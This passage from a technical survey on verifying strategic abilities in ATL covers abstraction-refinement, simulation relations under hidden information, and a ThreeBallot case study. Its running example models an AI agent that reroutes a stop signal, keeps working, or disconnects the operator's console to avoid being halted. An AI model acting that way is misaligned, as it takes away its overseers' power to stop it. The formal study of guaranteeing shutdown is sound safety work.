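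Pre′ lets op use a different move at each state q merged into t, whereas the rule for merged states requires a single move m that works at all of them. For example, if R merges r0 and r1, there may be two stop lines, with only the first working at r0 and only the second at r1. An operator who sees the current state can halt the agent at once, and Pre′ establishes this for R. Under the rule for merged states, op chooses a line at R and the agent then chooses the state where that line does not work, so the claim remains unproved. Both methods are sound in ordinary ATL, where players see the full state, but a strategy found with Pre′ may need information that the abstract model does not contain.

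### True, false or unknown

Restricting op and strengthening the agent can prove that op has an ability, but never that op lacks one. To settle both kinds of question, a model has to record what each player can certainly do and what each player can possibly do. De Alfaro and colleagues do this for turn-based games with the may- and must-transitions described earlier, except that a must-transition can lead to a *set* of abstract states. A must-transition goes from t to a set U if every concrete state merged into t has a step to some state that U covers.

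To see why sets are necessary, suppose a stop order always leads from r0 to h and from r1 to p. There is no must-transition from R to H, because r1 has no step to h, and none from R to P, because r0 has no step to p. But op can always move from R to one of the two, and the must-transition from R to {H, P} records this. Sets also matter in predicate abstraction, where a model describes program states only by a few chosen predicates. In an example from the paper, the predicates are "x is odd", "y > 0" and "z < 0", and the program executes x = z. The model does not record whether z is odd, so it does not determine whether x will be odd. A must-transition to a set of two abstract states still records that y and z keep their values.

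The truth value of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ at t depends on who moves there:

| Who moves at t | Certainly true if | Possibly true if |
|---|---|---|
| a member of A | φ is certainly true throughout some must-set | φ is possibly true at some may-successor |
| an opponent | φ is certainly true at every may-successor | every must-set has a state where φ is possibly true |

A formula is true in the abstract model if it is certainly true, false if it is not possibly true, and unknown otherwise. For every formula of the alternating-time μ-calculus, a value of true or false also holds in the concrete game, so only "unknown" can change when the model becomes more detailed.

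For a single goal, such as an eventual halt, exactly one of three cases holds at each state: the coalition certainly has a winning strategy, its opponents certainly have one for the opposite goal, or each side possibly has one. The third case is "unknown", which means that the abstract model is compatible with some concrete systems in which the coalition wins and others in which its opponents win.

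An engineer gets these verdicts by running two ordinary checks, one for the formula and one for its negation, on a game whose size is linear in that of the abstract model. For a given way of merging states, the construction is as precise as an abstraction of any form can be. But because must-transitions lead to sets of states, even a single-player system must be checked as a game. Checking ∀ and ∃ formulas therefore becomes as hard as checking ATL, and the complexity for arbitrary temporal formulas rises from PSPACE to doubly exponential time.

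In *An Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ball and Kupferman (2006) extend the idea to simultaneous moves, which the stop signal requires. In their models, each agent has transitions that underestimate its power and transitions that overestimate it, and formulas again have three possible values. Their relation between models depends on a chosen set of agents, as A-simulation does. They also show how a theorem prover can automate the reasoning for predicate abstraction.

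The two kinds of transition also solve the problem of the delegate button, which exists only at r0. The rule for merged states removes the button from op's moves at R. This is harmless for ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, but it hides the step that makes ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted false. If the model also includes an overestimate of op's power, the button reappears as a move op may have at R. The outer ∀G then covers that move, so the false claim is no longer provable.

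A model can use more than three truth values, for example to handle conflicting evidence from several sources. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) define a multi-valued version of ATL* in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* and show that abstraction with may- and must-transitions is a special case. The complexity of checking grows only linearly with the number of truth values. They also point out that one earlier three-valued semantics for ATL is not a conservative extension of the standard logic, so its results can differ from those of ordinary ATL even on a model with no uncertainty. A certificate based on a three-valued tool therefore has to specify which semantics the tool uses.

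### Refining a model that is too coarse

*Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) describes the practical difficulty as finding an abstraction detailed enough to keep at least one winning strategy but coarse enough to be tractable. Refinement starts with a coarse model and adds detail only where a check fails.

Take the system whose interlock works at r0 but not at r1, and merge these two states again. At r0, a stop order leads to h or p. At r1, it leads to r0 or r1. Whether op can force a halt in the merged model depends on who chooses the concrete state behind R:

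- If the agent chooses, it can always pick r1, and op can force a halt only from H and P.
- If op chooses, it can pick r0 and order a stop, so it can also force a halt from R.

The claim ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is therefore unknown at R. Either definite answer would be wrong, since the claim is true at r0 and false at r1.

*Counterexample-guided Control*, by Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, describes an algorithm that builds such a model automatically. The algorithm tries to control the coarse model. If this fails, it checks whether the reason for the failure also exists in the concrete system, and if not, it uses the false counterexample to refine the model. In a game, a counterexample has to be a strategy for the opponents. A single bad run, which can be enough in ordinary model checking, may only show that the coalition played badly. With simultaneous moves, the opponents' strategy may respond to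 the coalition's current move, as in the cautious order of play that ATL assumes.

In the example, the agent's strategy in the abstract model is "answer every move with R". Refinement then takes one step:

1. Start at r0 and let op order a stop.
2. The agent's strategy requires the next state to be r0 or r1, but a stop order at r0 can lead only to h or p. The counterexample is therefore spurious at r0.
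3. The order can leave the agent running only from r1, so the algorithm splits R into {r0} and {r1}.
4. In the new model, op can force a halt from r0. At r1, the agent can keep working forever, so the claim is false there.

In the fully unguarded system, the agent can carry out the same abstract strategy from r0 by immediately rerouting the signal and then working. The strategy is therefore a genuine counterexample, and no refinement is necessary.

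The algorithm can also choose where to split without examining a particular strategy. Op can certainly force a halt from H and P, and possibly from R. R is therefore on the boundary, so the algorithm splits off the concrete states in R where op can force the next state to be h or p. Only r0 qualifies, so the split is the same.

Refinement of a finite system always ends, because each step splits at least one abstract state and there are only finitely many concrete states. In the worst case, it ends with the full concrete model. The four-state example reaches that model after one step, because every distinction in it matters. On a larger system, the method saves work if most details do not affect the claim.

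Abstraction needs additional care when players see only part of the state. *Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2008) and *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone) address this case. *Component-based Abstraction Refinement for Timed Controller Synthesis* (Peter and Mattmüller) treats systems with real-time constraints.

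### The smallest model that keeps op's abilities

One can also start with the full model and remove everything that makes no difference to op. Control engineers usually work with a version of alternating simulation that Paulo Tabuada simplified for two players. A controller chooses an input u, and the environment then chooses the next state from the set Post(x, u) of states that can follow. For related states x in M and y in N, the matching condition is:

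For every input u at x, there is an input v at y such that every state in Post(y, v) has a related state in Post(x, u).

In *A Simpler Alternative*, Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo (2022) use this version to minimise finite models. They count two models as equivalent if there is an alternating simulation in each direction. This is weaker than alternating bisimulation, but it still ensures that a controller for a given specification exists in one model exactly when one exists in the other.

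Their algorithm first computes the largest alternating simulation from the model to itself, which shows the states where the controller has at least as much power as at others. In the interlocked system, r1 gives op at least as much power as r0. A stop order at r1 leads only to p, one of the two states that can follow a stop order at r0, and waiting has the same possible results at both. The reverse does not hold, since op cannot force the next state to be p from r0. The remaining steps are:

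1. Merge states that give the controller exactly the same power. There are none here.
2. Delete the controller's inputs that are never better than some other input. Stop and wait both remain, since each can enforce something that the other cannot.
3. Delete the environment's choices that only help the controller. When op waits, the agent can lead the system to r0 or r1. Since r1 is at least as good for op, the algorithm deletes the steps to r1.
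4. Delete unreachable states. With r0 as the initial state, r1 is no longer reachable.

The result is again the three-state model, with five steps instead of the original nine. Gleizer and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finds the smallest equivalent model, and that this model is unique apart from the names of its states and inputs. The algorithm runs in O(m²) time, where m is the number of transitions.

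The reduction is useful when many components run together, because the size of the combined game grows exponentially with their number. Alternating simulation is preserved under composition, so an engineer can minimise each component before combining them. In a case study, several control systems had to share a communication channel without their transmissions colliding. The best reduction made a component's model 50 times smaller, and in some cases the time to solve the scheduling problem fell by several orders of magnitude. However, the resulting controller may have fewer moves to choose from at each point than the most permissive controller for the original system.

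This minimisation is unsafe for claims about what op can *always* do. If the console has a delegate button, step 2 deletes it, because pressing it is never better for op than waiting. The algorithm then produces the same three-state model, in which ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted holds even though it is false for the console. Gleizer and colleagues study controllers for linear-time specifications, for which a useless button does not matter.

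### Systems with no limit on their size

Some systems have infinitely many states, for example because a message queue can grow without limit. Finite abstractions are still enough for safety formulas, which contain only fixed points of the shrinking kind used for G. An example is ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G ¬halted, the claim that op can keep the agent running. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that if such a formula is true at a state of a concrete game, even an infinite one, it can be proved on some finite three-valued model.

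A finite abstract model may be unable to prove that op can force a halt, even when the claim is true. Suppose a stop order takes effect only after the agent has processed all the messages ahead of it, one per step. The order always takes effect eventually, however long the queue. But a finite model has to merge infinitely many queue lengths, so a long enough countdown passes through the same abstract state twice before the halt. This creates a loop in the model that never reaches the halt, so the model can't prove the claim. Adding a fairness constraint that excludes such loops solves the problem. De Alfaro and colleagues cite a companion paper by Dams and Namjoshi that uses constraints of this kind to extend the completeness result to all μ-calculus formulas for systems with one player.

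A person can also prove the claim directly and let a computer check the proof. *Formalizing Alternating-time Temporal Logic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Luna, Sierra and Zanarini, 2014) defines ATL and concurrent game structures in Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The definitions place no limit on the number of states, players or moves. The paper defines the temporal operators by the same fixed points as the model-checking loops. To prove ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ at a state, a person must prove φ there and give moves for A after which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ holds again at every possible next state. The paper also proves a known complete set of ATL axioms in this system.

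Their main example extends the railway crossing to an unlimited number of trains that share one gate. They prove that whenever the system is in its initial state, with no requests, any given train and the controller can together ensure that the train enters the gate, whatever the other trains do. The proof contains an explicit strategy:

- The train requests entry and enters once it has permission.
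- The controller grants the request if this train has made one, and otherwise denies all requests.
- If a train is in the gate, the controller reopens it.

They also prove that neither the controller alone nor all the trains together can force a train into the gate. A model checker could establish these results only for a fixed number of trains.

Coq's logic is constructive, so a proof that someone can do something has to show how. Luna and colleagues could not fully prove one of the ATL axioms this way without adding the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. The axiom states that if φ is not bound to be false at the next state, then all players together can make it true. Their formalisation leaves out fairness constraints, and a person has to find each strategy and invariant, which a model checker does automatically.

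### Carrying a strategy back

Once op has a strategy in the abstract model, it needs a way to use it in the concrete system. If each concrete state has exactly one abstract partner, this takes four operations at every step:

1. Read the current concrete state q.
2. Find its abstract partner α(q).
3. Look up the strategy's move there.
4. Translate this move into a matching move at q.

Op no longer has to track the imaginary run from the proof of Lemma 1, because α supplies the current abstract state. The concrete strategy therefore needs no memory if the abstract one needs none. When a concrete state has several abstract partners, the controller may have to remember which one it is using.

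Physical systems need a further adjustment because quantities such as a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Engineers divide the range of possible values into cells and treat each cell as one abstract state. The environment then controls both the disturbances and the exact position within the cell. Exact agreement between the two models is often too strict a requirement, so approximate alternating simulation requires only that their outputs stay within a distance ε of each other. The engineer has to allow for this margin in the specification. If a robot must stop at least 1 metre from a barrier and ε is 0.1 metres, the abstract strategy has to keep it at least 1.1 metres away. Mallik's doctoral thesis extends controller design by abstraction to nonlinear systems with random disturbances, using abstract games that include chance moves.

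The fourth operation, translation, is the target of an objection from Gunther Reissig, Alexander Weber and Matthias Rungger. In 2017 they pointed out that under alternating simulation the right concrete input may depend on the exact state, while a real controller often receives only a rounded measurement. The controller may also have to contain the whole abstract model in order to follow the abstract run. They proposed *feedback refinement relations*, which place two conditions on every related pair of a concrete state x and an abstract state t:

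- Every input available at t is also available at x.
- If input u can lead from x to x′, then every abstract partner of x′ is a possible next state of t under u.

The controller can then use the abstract input unchanged, and it needs to know only one abstract partner of the current state. If each concrete state has a single partner, these conditions amount to the rule for merged states used to build the three-state model.

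The simpler controller does not always exist. *Classification of simulation relations for symbolic control* (2024) presents a controllable system for which no feedback refinement relation yields a valid controller, although an abstraction based on alternating simulation does. The two stop lines show how this can happen when r0 and r1 have to stay merged. No single line works in both states, so a controller that receives only the message "running" cannot choose correctly, while an operator who sees the exact state can. In the interlocked system, a stop order works in both r0 and r1, so op can force a halt even if the console shows only "running".

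## What if the operators cannot see the whole state?

So far, op has always known the exact state of the system. A real operator sees only what a console displays. Suppose an AI agent can run under either of two accounts, and the console shows that it is running but not which account it is using. Op has two stop procedures, one for disabling each account. Disabling the account in use halts the agent, but disabling the other alerts the agent, which then disconnects the console permanently.

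| State | op | agent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0: starting | any | account 1 | s1 |
| s0: starting | any | account 2 | s2 |
| s1: running under account 1 | procedure 1 | any | h |
| s1: running under account 1 | procedure 2 | any | d |
| s2: running under account 2 | procedure 1 | any | d |
| s2: running under account 2 | procedure 2 | any | h |
| h: halted | any | any | h |
| d: running, console disconnected | any | any | d |

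With full information, op can force a halt from s0 by checking which account the agent uses and choosing the procedure with the same number. If op sees only the console, s1 and s2 look the same, so op cannot force a halt. Whichever procedure op plans to use, the agent may have picked the other account.

An alternating simulation does not detect this loss, because its definition refers to labels, moves and next states but not to what a player sees. The full-information version and the console version have the same table, so the relation that pairs every state with itself is an {op}-simulation from the first to the second. Yet ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true at s0 in the first and false in the second. The proof of Theorem 6 fails at Lemma 1, which constructs op's new strategy by matching moves separately at each state. The resulting strategy uses procedure 1 at s1 and procedure 2 at s2, and op cannot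 follow it without knowing the account.

Hidden information also removes a guarantee that comes from taking turns. Only one player has a real choice at each state of this system, so with full information, either op could force a halt or the agent could prevent one. When op relies on the console, neither can. Whichever account the agent picks, op may happen to use the right procedure, so ⟦agent⟧F halted is true at s0 although ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false.

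### Strategies that fit what op can see

To describe hidden information, a model specifies for each player i which states look alike to i, written q ~ᵢ q′. A player must have the same moves at states that look alike, since otherwise the list of available moves would reveal the difference. A uniform strategy prescribes the same move in situations the player cannot tell apart. There are two common versions:

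- A *memoryless* uniform strategy chooses a move from the current state, with the same choice at q and q′ whenever q ~ᵢ q′.
- A uniform strategy with *perfect recall* chooses a move from the whole history, with the same choice after any two histories of equal length that look alike at every step.

Whether strategies have perfect recall or are memoryless makes no difference to ATL formulas under full information, but it can when information is hidden. Suppose a wrong procedure has no effect, so the operator can try again. An operator with perfect recall can force a halt from s0 by using procedure 1 and then, if the agent is still running, procedure 2. A memoryless operator has to repeat the same procedure for as long as the console shows "running", and that procedure may be the wrong one.

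A model can also give op a limited memory by including it in the state. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2022) uses memoryless strategies for this reason. Under such strategies, whatever a player remembers has to be part of what the player currently sees. A certificate for a halting claim should therefore specify both what the console shows and what the operator, or the operator's logbook, retains.

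Some claims make little sense when a player cannot recognise success. Under hidden information, Alur and colleagues allow ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ only if every member of A can observe the propositions in φ and everything that any player named in φ can observe. For ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, this requires only that op can see whether the agent has halted, because the outer quantifier belongs to the empty coalition, which has no members to restrict.

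### Having a winning strategy and knowing which one it is

At s1, there is a uniform strategy that leads to a halt, namely "use procedure 1". But op cannot know that this is the right one, since the same strategy fails at s2. ATL with hidden information therefore has two readings:

- Under the *objective* reading, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at q if A has uniform strategies that guarantee ψ on every run from q.
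- Under the *subjective* reading, the same strategies must guarantee ψ from q and from every state that some member of A cannot tell from q.

At s1 and s2, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is objectively true but subjectively false. Belardinelli and colleagues give the example of an election official who cannot see how people voted. If candidate 1 has won, the official can objectively bring about that candidate's victory by publishing the result, but has no strategy that does so in every case they consider possible.

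The subjective reading can also express knowledge. The formula φ U φ means that φ holds now. Under the subjective reading, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩(φ U φ) therefore means that φ holds at every state op considers possible, so op knows φ. The objective reading does not allow this definition of knowledge, because it leaves out the other states op considers possible.

Only the subjective reading guarantees that an operator who takes over at s1 can act on the claim. Under the objective reading, op can even appear unable to halt the agent now but able to do so from the next state. At s0, ∀X ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is objectively true, since the next state is s1 or s2 and a suitable procedure exists at each. But ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false at s0, because op would have to choose a single procedure for both states.

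The usual algorithm for ATL therefore fails. It works backwards from h and, under the objective reading, adds s1 and s2 in the first round. In the second round it adds s0 because every step from there leads to s1 or s2, but s0 does not belong in the result. Under the subjective reading, the algorithm can instead omit states that do belong. If a wrong procedure has no effect and op has perfect recall, "procedure 1, then procedure 2" forces a halt from both s1 and s2, even if op does not know which is the current state. But no single procedure leads to h from both, so the algorithm adds neither. *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017) gives this failure of the fixed-point equations as the reason abstraction methods for full information do not apply directly.

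### Why perfect recall can make checking impossible

A checker can in principle try every uniform memoryless strategy, because a finite model has only finitely many. Players with perfect recall have infinitely many uniform strategies. Alur and colleagues stated in the 2002 paper that ATL model checking is undecidable in this case, meaning no algorithm gives the correct answer for every model and formula. They relied on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis about games with several players. Dima and Ţiplea gave the first published formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

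They translate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a game with three players. Players 1 and 2 form a coalition with the goal ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, "we can avoid the error state forever". The game is built as follows:

1. Player 3's choices determine which cell of the tape a run represents. The runs that are possible at a given time, laid side by side, represent the whole tape. Extra runs between the cells serve as separators.
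2. Player 1 cannot tell the run for a cell from the run for the separator on its right. Player 2 cannot tell that separator from the run for the next cell.
3. Suppose the machine's head moves one cell to the right. In the run for the old cell, player 1 has to make a move that names the machine's new state, since any other move leads to the error state.
4. Because the strategy is uniform, player 1 makes the same move in the separator run. Player 2 then has to repeat it there, and therefore also makes it in the run for the next cell.

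In this way the next cell receives the correct information, although no player sees the whole tape. For a move to the left, the two players exchange roles. The coalition can avoid the error state forever exactly when the machine never stops. So an algorithm that could check this formula would also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever stops, which is impossible.

The construction needs two partners who see different things. For a single player, if one run looks like a second and the second looks like a third, all three look alike, so the player has to make the same move in all of them. Dima and Ţiplea also note that the strategies in the proof are primitive recursive, meaning they belong to a fairly simple class of computable rules, and conclude that the undecidability is due mainly to what the players cannot see.

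Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

- **No memory.** For ATL with memoryless strategies and a model that lists its states, checking is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, as in the earlier table of complexity results.
- **One player at a time.** If every quantifier names a single player, Alur and colleagues prove that checking is EXPTIME-complete, even with perfect recall. Their algorithm replaces the model with the game as that player sees it, which can be exponentially large. The problem is EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed formula.
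- **Ranked observation.** Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove a general theorem that transfers decidability from classes of games to ATL*. One such class consists of games with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next.
- **Public communication.** Other researchers have obtained decidability for broadcast systems, in which players share information only by messages that all of them receive.

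Model checking is therefore decidable for a single operator. This includes ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, which a checker can evaluate from the inside out as before. With two operators who must act together, it may be undecidable if each console shows something the other does not. A designer can avoid this by showing one operator everything the other sees, so that the two are ranked by what they can see.

### A simulation that takes hidden information into account

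To preserve abilities between models with hidden information, the relation has to compare strategies on all the states a coalition might confuse. Belardinelli and colleagues define such a relation for memoryless strategies, using the *common-knowledge neighbourhood* C(q). This set contains every state reachable from q by a chain in which each state looks the same as the next to some member of the coalition A. If A contains only one operator, op, then C(q) is the set of states that op cannot tell from q.

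A relation S is a simulation for A from M to N if every pair (u, v) in S meets four conditions:

1. The same propositions are true at u and v.
2. If a member i of A cannot tell v from v′ in N, then there is a state u′ in M that i cannot tell from u, and (u′, v′) is in S.
3. A fixed translation turns each uniform strategy of A on C(u) into a uniform strategy on C(v). For every pair (u′, v′) in S from these two neighbourhoods, each state that can follow v′ under the translated strategy has a partner that can follow u′ under the original one.
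4. If v has several partners in M, they all belong to the same neighbourhood.

Condition 2 rules out the relation from the start of this section, which pairs every state with itself. With the console, op cannot tell s1 from s2. In the full-information version, op can tell s1 from every other state, so no state of that version can serve as u′. In general, M must not give A better information than N does.

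Condition 3 changes the order of the choices. An ordinary A-simulation lets A choose a different matching move for each pair of states. Suppose an abstract model merges s1 and s2 into one state R, where a single move, stop, leads to H. An ordinary {op}-simulation can match stop with procedure 1 at s1 and procedure 2 at s2. Condition 3 requires the translation to turn "stop at R" into one procedure for both states. Any single procedure leads to d from one of them, and d matches no state that stop can lead to from R.

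Condition 4 prevents the abstract model from giving the player memory that the real player lacks. Suppose a wrong procedure has no effect, as in the variant where a memoryless operator cannot force a halt. Let M be a model of this system whose console also shows whether the number of attempts so far is even or odd. In M, op can force a halt by using procedure 1 at even counts and procedure 2 at odd ones. If we pair each state of M with the real state it represents, the first three conditions hold, because the counter does not affect what a procedure does. But s1 is paired with two states of M, one for each display, and op can tell them apart, so condition 4 fails.

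The first published version of the relation, in the conference paper *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to ThreeBallot* by Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, did not include this condition. In the later paper, they use a counterexample like the attempt counter to show that the original preservation theorem is false even for ATL, and they prove a corrected one.

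According to the corrected theorem, a bisimulation preserves every ATL* formula whose quantifiers all name the coalition A, including formulas with negation, under both the objective and the subjective reading. The bisimulation again has to meet the conditions in both directions. One direction is enough for the A-fragment, because the central proposition in the proof carries A's strategies from M to N, as Lemma 1 does for full information. The earlier repair, requiring the same relation to be an ∅-simulation as well, also works for ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted.

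Checking for a bisimulation takes polynomial time with full information, but Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the corresponding problem with hidden information is NP-hard. Their upper bound is the fifth level of the polynomial hierarchy, which allows five alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all". They say that in practice a person has to propose the smaller model and the relation, then verify the relation by hand.

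The converse of the theorem also fails. Belardinelli and colleagues construct models that satisfy the same formulas but have no bisimulation of this kind between them. With full information, a failed match means that some formula separates the two models. Such a formula may not exist when information is hidden, so the engineer cannot tell from the failure alone whether the coalition has lost an ability.

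### A test on a voting protocol

Belardinelli and colleagues tried their method on ThreeBallot, a paper voting system designed to be verifiable without cryptography. Each voter gets a ballot of three strips and marks the chosen candidate on two strips and every other candidate on one. The voter then separates the strips, puts them into the ballot box, and takes home a copy of one, which the voter can later look for among the published strips. Officials count the votes by adding up each candidate's marks and subtracting the number of voters.

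The property they checked is a form of coercion resistance, which requires that an attacker, who is also one of the voters, has no strategy for learning how another voter voted. They compared three models:

- The full model includes every order in which a voter's three strips may occur.
- The sorted model keeps only one order for each set of strips.
- The counting model replaces the published strips with a running count for each candidate.

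A proof by hand shows that the three models are bisimilar for the attacker, as long as the formulas refer only to how people voted. The smaller models cannot be used to check whether voters can verify their own strips, because that property refers to the published strips. The table shows the conference paper's model sizes and running times for the model checker MCMAS, with a two-hour limit.

| Voters | Candidates | Full model | Sorted model | Counting model |
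|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 million states, 0.9 s | 196,388 states, 0.4 s | 4,406 states, 0.2 s |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 billion states, 7.8 s | 192 million states, 3.4 s | 39,201 states, 0.7 s |
| 4 | 2 | over 2 hours | 226 billion states, 823 s | 3.1 million states, 2.4 s |
| 5 | 2 | not reported | not reported | 65.7 million states, 17 s |
| 2 | 3 | 244 million states, 24 s | 8.1 million states, 15 s | 101,993 states, 0.4 s |
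| 3 | 3 | over 2 hours | 104 billion states, 4,808 s | 3.8 million states, 4.3 s |
| 4 | 3 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | 2.2 billion states, 44 s |

Abstraction reduces the number of states more than the running time. With three voters and two candidates, the counting model has about 370,000 times fewer states than the full model, but checking it is only about eleven times faster. MCMAS stores sets of states symbolically, so the number of states is a poor predictor of how long a check takes.

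These runs used full-information strategies for the attacker because the MCMAS options for uniform strategies gave inconsistent results or crashed. This was safe because every check found that the attacker had no successful strategy. Full information can only add strategies, so an attacker who fails with it also fails without it. The same shortcut works for the claim that an AI agent cannot prevent a halt, where assuming that the agent sees everything is cautious. It does not work for ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, because assuming that op sees everything can make a false claim appear true.

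The later paper reports some runs with uniform strategies, where the benefit of the smaller model is much less clear. For two voters and three candidates, the sorted model had about a thirtieth as many states as the full one but took 29 seconds to check instead of 12.8. With four candidates, MCMAS finished the full model in about an hour and ran out of time on the sorted one. With three voters and two candidates, MCMAS crashed on both models. The symbolic representation can grow even when the number of states shrinks, so a correct abstraction does not guarantee a faster check.

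The results also do not fully verify ThreeBallot, because the models leave out the strip that voters take home, which a coercer could demand to see.

### Replacing hidden information with uncertainty in the model

Another approach turns the hidden-information game into a full-information game in which a formula may be "undefined". It uses the may- and must-transitions described earlier but needs a different definition of "false". In some three-valued semantics for full information, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is false if A's opponents can enforce the opposite. With hidden information, neither side may be able to enforce its goal, as at s0. The new definition therefore tests whether A would still fail if its powers were overestimated.

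Belardinelli and Lomuscio do this for memoryless strategies. They describe each player by its own local states and build the abstraction player by player, so they can construct a finite model directly from an infinite system. Their example is a tunnel with two trains and a controller that counts how often each train has passed and gives priority to the one with the lower count. The counts have no upper limit, so the system has infinitely many states. They prove that a formula that is true or false in the abstraction has the same value in the original system.

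For perfect recall, the abstraction-refinement framework that Belardinelli developed with Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone merges all the states in each common-knowledge neighbourhood of the coalition. In the resulting model:

- A proposition is true or false at a merged state if it has that value at all the original states, and undefined otherwise.
- May- and must-transitions have the same meaning as before, but each belongs to a particular combination of moves and leads to a single merged state.
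- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if A can guarantee ψ using only moves that have must-transitions, against everything the may-transitions allow. It is false if every strategy that uses A's possible moves has a run of must-transitions on which ψ is false. Otherwise it is undefined.

The soundness theorem of Belardinelli and colleagues covers ATL* formulas in which every quantifier names the same coalition A. If such a formula is true or false in the abstract model, it has the same value in the original game with uniform strategies and perfect recall, under the objective reading. To prove the positive case, they base each of A's moves on the history of merged states. Two histories that look alike to a member of A pass through the same merged states, so that member makes the same move after both, which makes the strategy uniform.

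When the console for the interlocked stop signal shows only "running", the method merges r0 and r1, which requires treating the agent's moves reroute and restore as one move, "switch". As in the three-state model, op can force a halt by ordering a stop, so ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true in the abstract model and therefore in the original. The same strategy works from both r0 and r1, so the claim is also subjectively true.

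For the two stop procedures, the method leaves the claim undefined at s0, although the correct answer is "false". It merges s1 and s2, and each procedure then has may-transitions to h and d but no must-transition. Op therefore has no move that can establish the claim, and no run of must-transitions can refute it. No algorithm could give a definite and correct answer for every model, because the underlying problem is undecidable.

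If a formula is undefined, the framework looks for a merged state responsible and tries to split it. Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate this with two trains and a controller at a junction, who each choose left or right. A train coordinates with the controller if both choose the same side. The controller can then carry out the choice or ask for a new one. Train 1 cannot see what train 2 chose, and the controller cannot always tell which train matched its own choice. The formula in this example means that train 1 and the controller can coordinate on the left and then reach a final agreement before returning to the start.

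The original model has eight states. In four of them, s1 to s4, train 1 has matched the controller's choice, on the left in s1 and s2 and on the right in s3 and s4. Train 1 cannot tell s1 from s2 or s3 from s4, and the controller cannot tell s2 from s3, so these pairs link all four states. Merging them gives an abstract model with five states. "Train 1 and the controller have coordinated on the left" is undefined at the merged state, so the whole formula is too.

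The algorithm then examines which choices lead to the merged state. The system reaches s1 or s2 only if train 1 and the controller both chose left, and s3 or s4 only if both chose right. Any one coalition strategy therefore leads to only one of these pairs, so the members never have to tell the pairs apart. The algorithm splits the merged state into {s1, s2} and {s3, s4}. The formula is true in the refined model, and a second theorem guarantees that it is also true in the original game.

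This kind of split does not help op with the two stop procedures, because the agent, not op, determines whether the system reaches s1 or s2. The splitting procedure always ends after finitely many splits and takes polynomial time for ATL, but it leaves some formulas undefined.

An engineer can apply the soundness theorem to the inner formula of ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, but not to the whole formula, which names two coalitions. If ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true at every merged state that contains a reachable concrete state, then op can force a halt from every reachable concrete state. This test is more likely to fail for two operators acting together. If op1 confuses s1 with s2, and op2 confuses s2 with s3, the abstraction merges all three, even if both operators can tell s1 from s3.

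## When is ATL too weak, and what do strategy logics add?

Most of the time, an operator wants the agent to keep working and wants only the power to stop it. In ATL, this requirement is

⟨⟨op⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted).

The formula is true at r0 in the interlocked system, because op can wait forever and could order a stop at any time. To order one, op has to drop the strategy of waiting, which ATL permits at each nested quantifier. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) note in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* that in ATL*, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⟨⟨A′⟩⟩ψ means the same as ⟨⟨A′⟩⟩ψ, so the outer choice has no effect.

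Under the irrevocable strategies of Ågotnes and colleagues, the formula is false at r0 and in every other system, because a strategy that keeps the agent running forever never halts it.

### When a strategy should stay in force

The ATL reading suits a person at a console, who can change plans at any moment. The requirement then concerns what the operator is able to do, even if the operator never does it.

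It does not suit a watchdog program that op installs and leaves alone. Suppose the model also has a proposition "alarm", and compare

- ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G(alarm → ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted)
- ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G(alarm → F halted).

In the interlocked system, the strategy "wait forever" establishes the first formula, because op could still order a stop after each alarm. A watchdog that follows this strategy ignores every alarm. The second formula is in ATL* and has no inner quantifier, so the strategy op chooses at the start must itself produce the halt. If the watchdog already exists, the engineer can also restrict op to the watchdog's moves and check that every alarm leads to a halt.

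Dropping the inner quantifier no longer helps when one player's strategy has to stay fixed while others choose theirs. Laroussinie gives the example of a server S with clients A₁, …, Aₙ. The server should have a single strategy under which each client can get its requests granted. Three attempts to write this in ATL or ATL* fail:

- ⟨⟨S⟩⟩G ⋀ᵢ(reqᵢ → ⟨⟨Aᵢ⟩⟩F grantᵢ) discards the server's strategy at the inner quantifier, so each client would have to force a grant against any behaviour of the server.
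- ⟨⟨S⟩⟩G ⋀ᵢ(reqᵢ → ⟨⟨S, Aᵢ⟩⟩F grantᵢ) lets the server choose a different strategy for each client.
- ⟨⟨S, A₁, …, Aₙ⟩⟩G ⋀ᵢ(reqᵢ → F grantᵢ) assumes that the clients cooperate.

The same difficulty arises if a company installs one gatekeeper program and wants each of several supervisors to be able to halt the agent without the others' help while that program runs.

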